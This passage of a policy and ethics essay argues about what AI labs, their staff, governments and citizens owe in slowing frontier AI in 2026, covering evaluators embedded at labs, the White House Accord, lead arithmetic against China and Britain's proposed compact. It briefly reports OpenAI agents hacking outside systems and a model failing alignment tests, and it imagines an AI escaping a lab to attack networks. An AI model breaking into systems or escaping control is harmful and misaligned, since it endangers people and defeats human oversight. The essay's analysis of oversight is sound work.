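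They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this promise is unconditional and very demanding. But a lab could keep racing for years without admitting it had broken the promise, because nobody has said what would count as giving up control. OpenAI also argued that careful labs would fall behind without shared rules. If so, it has good reason to publish the terms it would sign.

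In November, Anthropic moved from general steps to the outline of a law. Amodei proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing of the whole frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had taken "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hoped to formalise them over time.

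A company that follows a rule before the law requires it shows rivals and legislators that the rule is workable. But until Anthropic formalises these steps, it can drop them as it dropped its promise to pause. No one could enforce the proposed speed limit on self-improvement without figures like those in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with employee-like access who check a lab's safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

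Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. The company is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the Hugging Face attack, but a review of one incident is much narrower than lasting access.

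Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of METR's evaluators, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information from what it publishes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In the November assessment, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, reveal that there were redactions, and state whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The answer was uncertain even with full access, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

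Rivals have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, so its independence is very important. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. SE Gyges argues that financial auditors with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

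Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf also argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company, and that one who earns as much will probably be living on money from the company's backers. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

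Under Anthropic's own rules, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. This meets part of the criticism, but the rules do not cover friendships or hopes of a future job. Using several evaluators helps more, since one can notice what another has missed. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

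SE Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR can still inform Anthropic's rivals. An evaluator without legal powers could not deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can supply the information that labs in an assurance game mainly need. Anthropic could end the arrangement, but people would notice, and rivals would draw conclusions from it.

### The White House Accord

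On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

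The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding".

A promise can create a duty without any law behind it, and each signatory has given the others and the public a reason to rely on its word. A signatory that never lets in an outside evaluator will have broken its promise, and it cannot excuse this by saying the promise was unenforceable.

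However, the Accord binds the six companies only to control and audit their own work. It does not require them to slow down, so a lab could comply fully while training models as fast as its chips allow. The Accord also does not make the signatories an organised group in Collins's sense, because they made their promises separately and did not adopt a procedure for deciding anything together. No Chinese lab signed it.

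The Accord could still lead to something better. If all six admit evaluators, those evaluators could check a limit on pace once the labs agreed on one. Nvidia's signature may also matter later, since any limits built into chips would need the company's help. Amodei was about right when he told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

### The critics and the stock market

On 12 September, David Sacks dared the labs to pace themselves without waiting for government. OpenAI partly met the challenge by halting training less than two weeks later and then shelving a model. Anthropic let in its evaluators, though no law required it. Both labs gave something up by acting this way, which is evidence against Sacks's suspicion that the labs were insincere.

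The companies' actions do not fully meet the duty, because neither company adopted a lasting limit on its own pace. Sacks also seemed to lower his standard. He had demanded voluntary slowing, but after the Accord, which involves voluntary auditing and slows nobody down, he declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Karpf, objecting from the opposite side, argues that the labs should not police themselves at all. Supervisors in banks have influence because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. The February change to its policy gives that prediction some support.

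The charge that Amodei wants self-regulation is only partly fair. His September plan called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other labs, and his November essay was about legislation. Karpf would reply that Anthropic favours laws that impose on its rivals what it already does. That may be true, but a company that had adopted a good practice early would be expected to favour the same laws. The test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than others, such as a limit that applies to the leading lab first.

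Stock market listings work against any such rule. Anthropic confidentially filed to go public three days before its June call for a coordinated pause. In its leaked prospectus, Basu reports, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares began trading on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Karpf concludes from the timetable that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

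OpenAI did delay going public. Berkowitz reports that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company, and later that it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Private investors want growth too, so staying private leaves most of the pressure in place.

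A company can go public and still be free to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders in Anthropic would have almost no control. A trust, whose members may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the vote on nearly everything else. This protects Anthropic's freedom to slow down, so its leaders cannot plausibly say that shareholders would have forced them to race.

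The remaining pressure comes from the share price, which affects employees who own stock and everyone whose savings depend on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked about 40% of the US stock market's value to investors' expectations about AI. A slowdown could therefore hurt many people who have never worked for a lab. Labs and governments should take that loss into account, but it is far smaller than the harm the duty is meant to prevent.

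### What employees owe

When a company fails in its duty, its employees inherit only part of it. On Collins's account, members must use their roles to help the group do what it should, so how much an employee must do depends on what the role allows. A safety chief can recommend against a release, while an accountant may be able to do little more than speak up. Whatever their influence, employees also have a personal duty not to endanger people. An engineer who believes that a particular training run is too dangerous should refuse to work on it, even if a colleague will take over.

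Signing the July statement was not very risky, since Amodei and other senior figures signed too. It was still worth doing, because employees at each company could see how many people elsewhere shared their view, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. But signing is the easiest part of an employee's duty, just as giving a speech is the easiest part of a lab's, and someone who signs in July and spends August making training faster has done only that part.

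Pressing from inside can achieve more, though at OpenAI in 2026 it both succeeded and failed. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed alignment tests, which someone had to run, report and defend. But a New York Times investigation that Basu describes found that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings still mean that the executives cannot plead ignorance, and they give boards and evaluators something to investigate.

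Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Berkowitz reports that by 13 September legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with the threat. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI became more cautious after resignations and viral warnings from former researchers, but accidents were happening at the same time and nobody can separate the effects.

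Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. According to the same newsletter, Hubinger personally estimates the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judges that current models pose little risk. Someone with those beliefs can reasonably think they are most useful inside the company, while there is still time to influence future models.

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio disagrees, and on 8 October he published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The advice is most convincing for people whose work makes models more capable, because the company loses at least some time replacing them. It is least convincing for someone in a position to stop a dangerous release, whose replacement might approve it. If everyone who cares about safety leaves and nobody else does, people who care less will make the decisions.

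A quiet resignation also achieves much less than an explained one. If labs respond to losing candidates as strongly as Amodei believes, they should respond at least as strongly to losing experienced staff who say publicly what would have persuaded them to stay. Leaving does not end the duty, since a former employee can still press the company from outside.

An employee deciding whether to leave faces the same problem as a lab deciding whether to pause. One departure may change little, while several hundred could make a training run impossible. Employees could solve this with the kind of commitment their employers have not made. For example, 500 researchers could each promise to stop work on any training run above a published limit, provided that at least 400 others make the same promise. Nobody would have to risk a job alone, and the company could not quickly replace so many people. More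 than twice that number signed the July statement, although they were spread across several labs. An employee who stays because too few others would act should be willing to sign such a promise, and to help write it if nobody else has.

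## What states owe and what they have done

A government can order a lab within its borders to slow down, while the lab's employees can only press it to. A state therefore has fewer excuses than a lab for failing to slow AI development at home. Abroad, it is in much the same position as a lab, because neither can give orders to its rivals.

### What sets a state apart from a lab

The United States, China and Britain are each organised groups, so they can have duties even on Collins's strict view. Internal disagreement does not change this. If Congress passed a limit on training and the president vetoed it, the United States would still have been able to adopt the limit, just as a company is able to slow down even if its board overrules a chief executive who wants to.

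A state can also pass a law that binds every lab on its territory. Such a law largely removes the labs' need to trust one another, and heavy enough penalties would restrain even a lab that only wanted to win. The labs could threaten to move abroad, but they would have to take many thousands of chips with them, and the state can control their export. A government therefore cannot use competition among its own labs as an excuse for inaction, because it sets the rules under which they compete.

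States also owe special duties to their own citizens, who pay taxes, obey the law and rely on the government to protect them from dangers they cannot handle alone. These duties have limits, which count against the view some people hold that a government must put the national lead in AI first. Parents may spend their money on their own child instead of a stranger's, but they may not drive through a crowd to get the child to school on time. Likewise, a government may favour its own citizens when it shares out the benefits of AI, but it may not let its labs impose a grave risk on everyone else for its citizens' sake.

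Duties to citizens may favour coordination, because an AI catastrophe would cross borders. The United States has about 340 million people. If an agreement lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 3.4 million American lives on average. For China, with 1.4 billion people, the figure is 14 million. Even governments that cared only about their own citizens would have good reason to give up a lot for such an agreement. They would still have opposing interests over who leads in AI afterwards.

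### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Anthropic gives part of the reasoning in a paper on competition with China. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules for it, and that their main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage. The full argument needs four premises:

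1. It would be very bad if an authoritarian rival took the lead.
2. The rival will not slow down just because the democracy does.
3. Slowing down uses up the lead.
4. The extra safety from slowing for longer would not make up for losing the lead.

Together they imply that a democracy may slow down alone only until its lead runs out. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump's view of AI as a contest to be won, but a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead and still win.

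Some arithmetic shows how much time a lead can buy. Suppose two countries normally advance at the same pace, with one of them L months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, and the follower moves at a fraction r of its own. The lead then lasts

L ÷ (r − s)

months. The table uses the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI found for American models over Chinese ones. The last column gives the delay to the leader's progress by the time its rival catches up.

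| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | How long the lead lasts | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | No limit | No limit |

If China keeps going at full speed, the United States can delay the frontier by at most seven months, the length of its lead. Slowing gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, so on these figures the rest of the time has to come from slowing China as well.

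Foreign labs might slow down even without an agreement. The essay *America First* suggests, as speculation, that coordination among American labs alone could slow the frontier and preserve their lead, if foreign labs' progress depends on copying American models. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from those models, which would show how much foreign labs would slow if American labs did. However, it also imagines labs slowing their public releases while internal progress continues at close to its usual pace. That would protect the lead but do little about the danger from systems inside the labs.

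In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) challenges the third premise more directly, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If the Chinese lab caught up, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

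Pacing might also slow labs down less than it seems to. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a rival could erase most of a lab's lead overnight.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American labs stay divided, but an American lab with a third of the country's total would still have three times as much as all of China. Failing export controls are a bigger worry, because the whole argument depends on the gap in chips. Parrack also takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks only whether the American lead is large enough to allow it. An American lab that merely kept pace with China would be safe only if that pace was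 safe.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also make countries powerful. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This reply to the first premise is strong when the lead is only a few months, but weaker if AI can soon improve itself so fast that a few months are decisive.

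The fourth premise assumes that keeping the lead is fairly safe. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of trying to keep it: a rival may overtake the leader anyway, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Some analysts worry, for example, that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines. Others doubt it, but a government that feared this might strike early in a crisis. A government falling behind might also be tempted to let AI make launch decisions.

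### Why a short lead is a reason to negotiate

A rule that lets countries slow AI development only by the length of their lead doesn't let a country that is behind slow at all. If both the United States and China followed it, the leader would slow until they were level, and then both would race at full speed. Neither government should want that result, and only an agreement between them can reliably prevent it.

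The leader should negotiate early, because it has the most to offer while it is ahead. It can promise to hold back and offer to relax its chip controls. The reasons for the follower, China, to accept are less obvious, since a mutual slowdown could lock in its disadvantage. But China cannot regulate American labs, and an agreement could protect it from their accidents and from a sudden American advantage. The lead argument is therefore a reason for both states to negotiate, as well as for the leader not to slow alone for too long.

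In September 2026 Amodei described several levels of possible agreement with China, according to ABC News. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

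The comparison is helpful, though missiles are easier to count. A ban on biological weapons would not slow AI, but the inspectors and procedures for enforcing it could later help enforce a limit on the pace of AI development.

### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments took a small step toward coordinating on AI on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The US government announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026). China confirmed both the next day, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the two sides planned another exchange for November. Before the summit, their economic officials had also discussed giving each other early warning of threats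 (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

The United States and China now have an agreed way to reach each other after an AI accident, which is a step towards a shared structure. If an AI system escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But neither side can use an incident channel to learn how fast the other is training new models, and a dialogue limited to exchanging views produces no decisions. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and their first agreement to cap missiles came almost nine years later. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing, Washington and Beijing have much less time to agree on limits.

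Trump's statements on AI regulation have varied. On 14 September he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord with the labs. On 9 November Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails, provided that they did not leave the country far behind China. This position is close to the lead argument, and it is compatible with a limit that also binds China.

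Ten days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. A president who opposes only globalist rules could still sign an American law, but with either wording, the remark was a step away from a structure shared between states.

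Xi sounded more willing. At their meeting that day he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But he also told the summit that AI was an engine of growth and urged its wider use. His reported remarks are a useful sign that China might share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe, but they included no offer to slow Chinese development, set limits or allow inspections.

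Days earlier, the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). Chip controls can support either a slowdown or a race. By slowing the rival, they let the leader slow down for longer, and Amodei wants Washington to keep them while it negotiates with China. But if the leader continues at full speed, they only help it pull ahead and give China more reason for distrust. The new restrictions came without a limit on American AI development, so for now they are a step away from coordination. Washington could change that by offering to relax them in return for inspections.

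Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Agreements on easy subjects do build some trust, but they can also become a way to put off the hard ones.

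### The new Congress

Some American legislators want to go much further than the president. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not become law by early December. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

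An American law would solve the coordination problem among American labs but not between states. The lead argument implies that the law should restrain the labs only as long as the United States stays ahead. Congress could write this into the law by letting the limit continue only if China adopted a matching one. The United States would then have made a conditional commitment of a kind no lab has yet made to its rivals, and China would have a specific offer to respond to.

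Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Even if no bill passes, subpoenas might obtain the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Legislators who expect a veto still have reason to draft the limit now, so that it is ready if an accident changes the president's mind.

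### Britain's proposal

In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain should act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

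- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the pace of development. A lab could meet the second and third and still train models as fast as possible. The first might require a slowdown if capabilities grew faster than control over them, but only if the Compact specified how much control is enough and who judges whether a lab has it.

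Britain still did more to organise other states than give a speech. It promised that its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and it opened the institute's expertise to other countries. Other governments can accept, amend or refuse draft standards. Burnham also published a letter in which the institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Because that warning was public, G20 governments can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister presents the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", deliberately borrowing Trump's word.

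Britain is well placed to help coordinate a slowdown in AI. It is not leading the AI race, so rivals have less reason to suspect it of protecting a lead. It also has some direct authority over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### Other states

Most states have no frontier lab, but several control something that the labs need:

| What the state controls | Examples | What it could do |
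|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | Sell only to factories that register their chips |
| Chip factories | Taiwan, South Korea | Record who buys each advanced chip |
| A large market | European Union | Admit only models from labs that accept inspections |
| Data centres | Gulf states, Malaysia | Refuse training runs above an agreed limit |

States that supply the chip industry can't argue as easily as a lab can that acting alone would make no difference. If one lab stops, others can build similar models, but only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could therefore affect the whole race by itself, but it also has much to lose, since larger powers might retaliate. The burden would be lighter if the supplier states acted together, so each has a duty to propose common terms to the others, such as a shared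 register of chips.

States that sell to the labs also add to the danger, and they share the duty not to endanger people. A state with no chips, data centres or large market owes less because it can do less, but it can still support common rules and refuse to shelter developers trying to escape them. Such shelter would matter most if the leading states paused, because others could then catch up.

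Countries without AI labs have duties, but they can also fairly demand a part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their citizens would die in a global catastrophe too, yet they have no say in American or Chinese policy. A body controlled only by the United States and China would exclude other countries from that decision.

### What citizens owe

Citizens' obligations, like those of a lab's employees, depend on what their role allows. For most, this means voting, writing to representatives, and joining or supporting organisations that press for a slowdown. One vote rarely decides anything, but a citizen can also persuade others, and a movement can change what politicians think is safe to support. Citizens of authoritarian states have fewer ways to influence policy and face greater danger when they try, so most of them owe much less. A Chinese scientist who advises the government may still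 owe more than an ordinary American voter.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose that labour movements could win an enforceable international ban on advanced AI research. They start from a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents may be a mistake, because accidents could frighten the public into supporting a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people be harmed for such an uncertain benefit. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, a large one might come too late, and there might be no warning at all.

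Job losses are harder to dismiss. If AI replaced many workers quickly, unions, small businesses and others could unite against it, and labour movements might coordinate across borders better than a small group of safety experts could. Speed matters to the argument because when jobs disappear gradually, governments can calm people with concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain.

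Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest supporters of a ban might at first favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects. They call this "ethically dubious" but more acceptable than exploiting accidents, because society usually lets companies replace workers with machines. They also warn that mass unemployment could help authoritarian movements, raise tensions between states and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan might need some activists to speed up automation while others organised the backlash, and it could fail if the public found out.

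Citizens can accept the alliance with labour but reject the plan to hurt workers first. Deliberately making workers poorer to recruit them wrongs the people the movement claims to protect. The plan would also bring the labs more revenue, which they could spend on developing AI faster.

The timing Sterri and Skjelbred predict is also doubtful. They expect widespread automation to come before AI threatens human survival, because investors will want profits along the way. But OpenAI's agents were breaking into outside systems in the summer of 2026, before any mass unemployment, and AI that speeds up AI research could become dangerous without replacing many workers elsewhere.

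A labour movement might also settle for a rule that protects jobs by restricting where companies use AI, while the labs go on training stronger models. China does not allow independent trade unions, so pressure from labour is weakest in the state whose agreement the United States needs most. American workers could still press their own government to make China an offer, and unions could ask for a limit on training, with inspections, as well as job protection.
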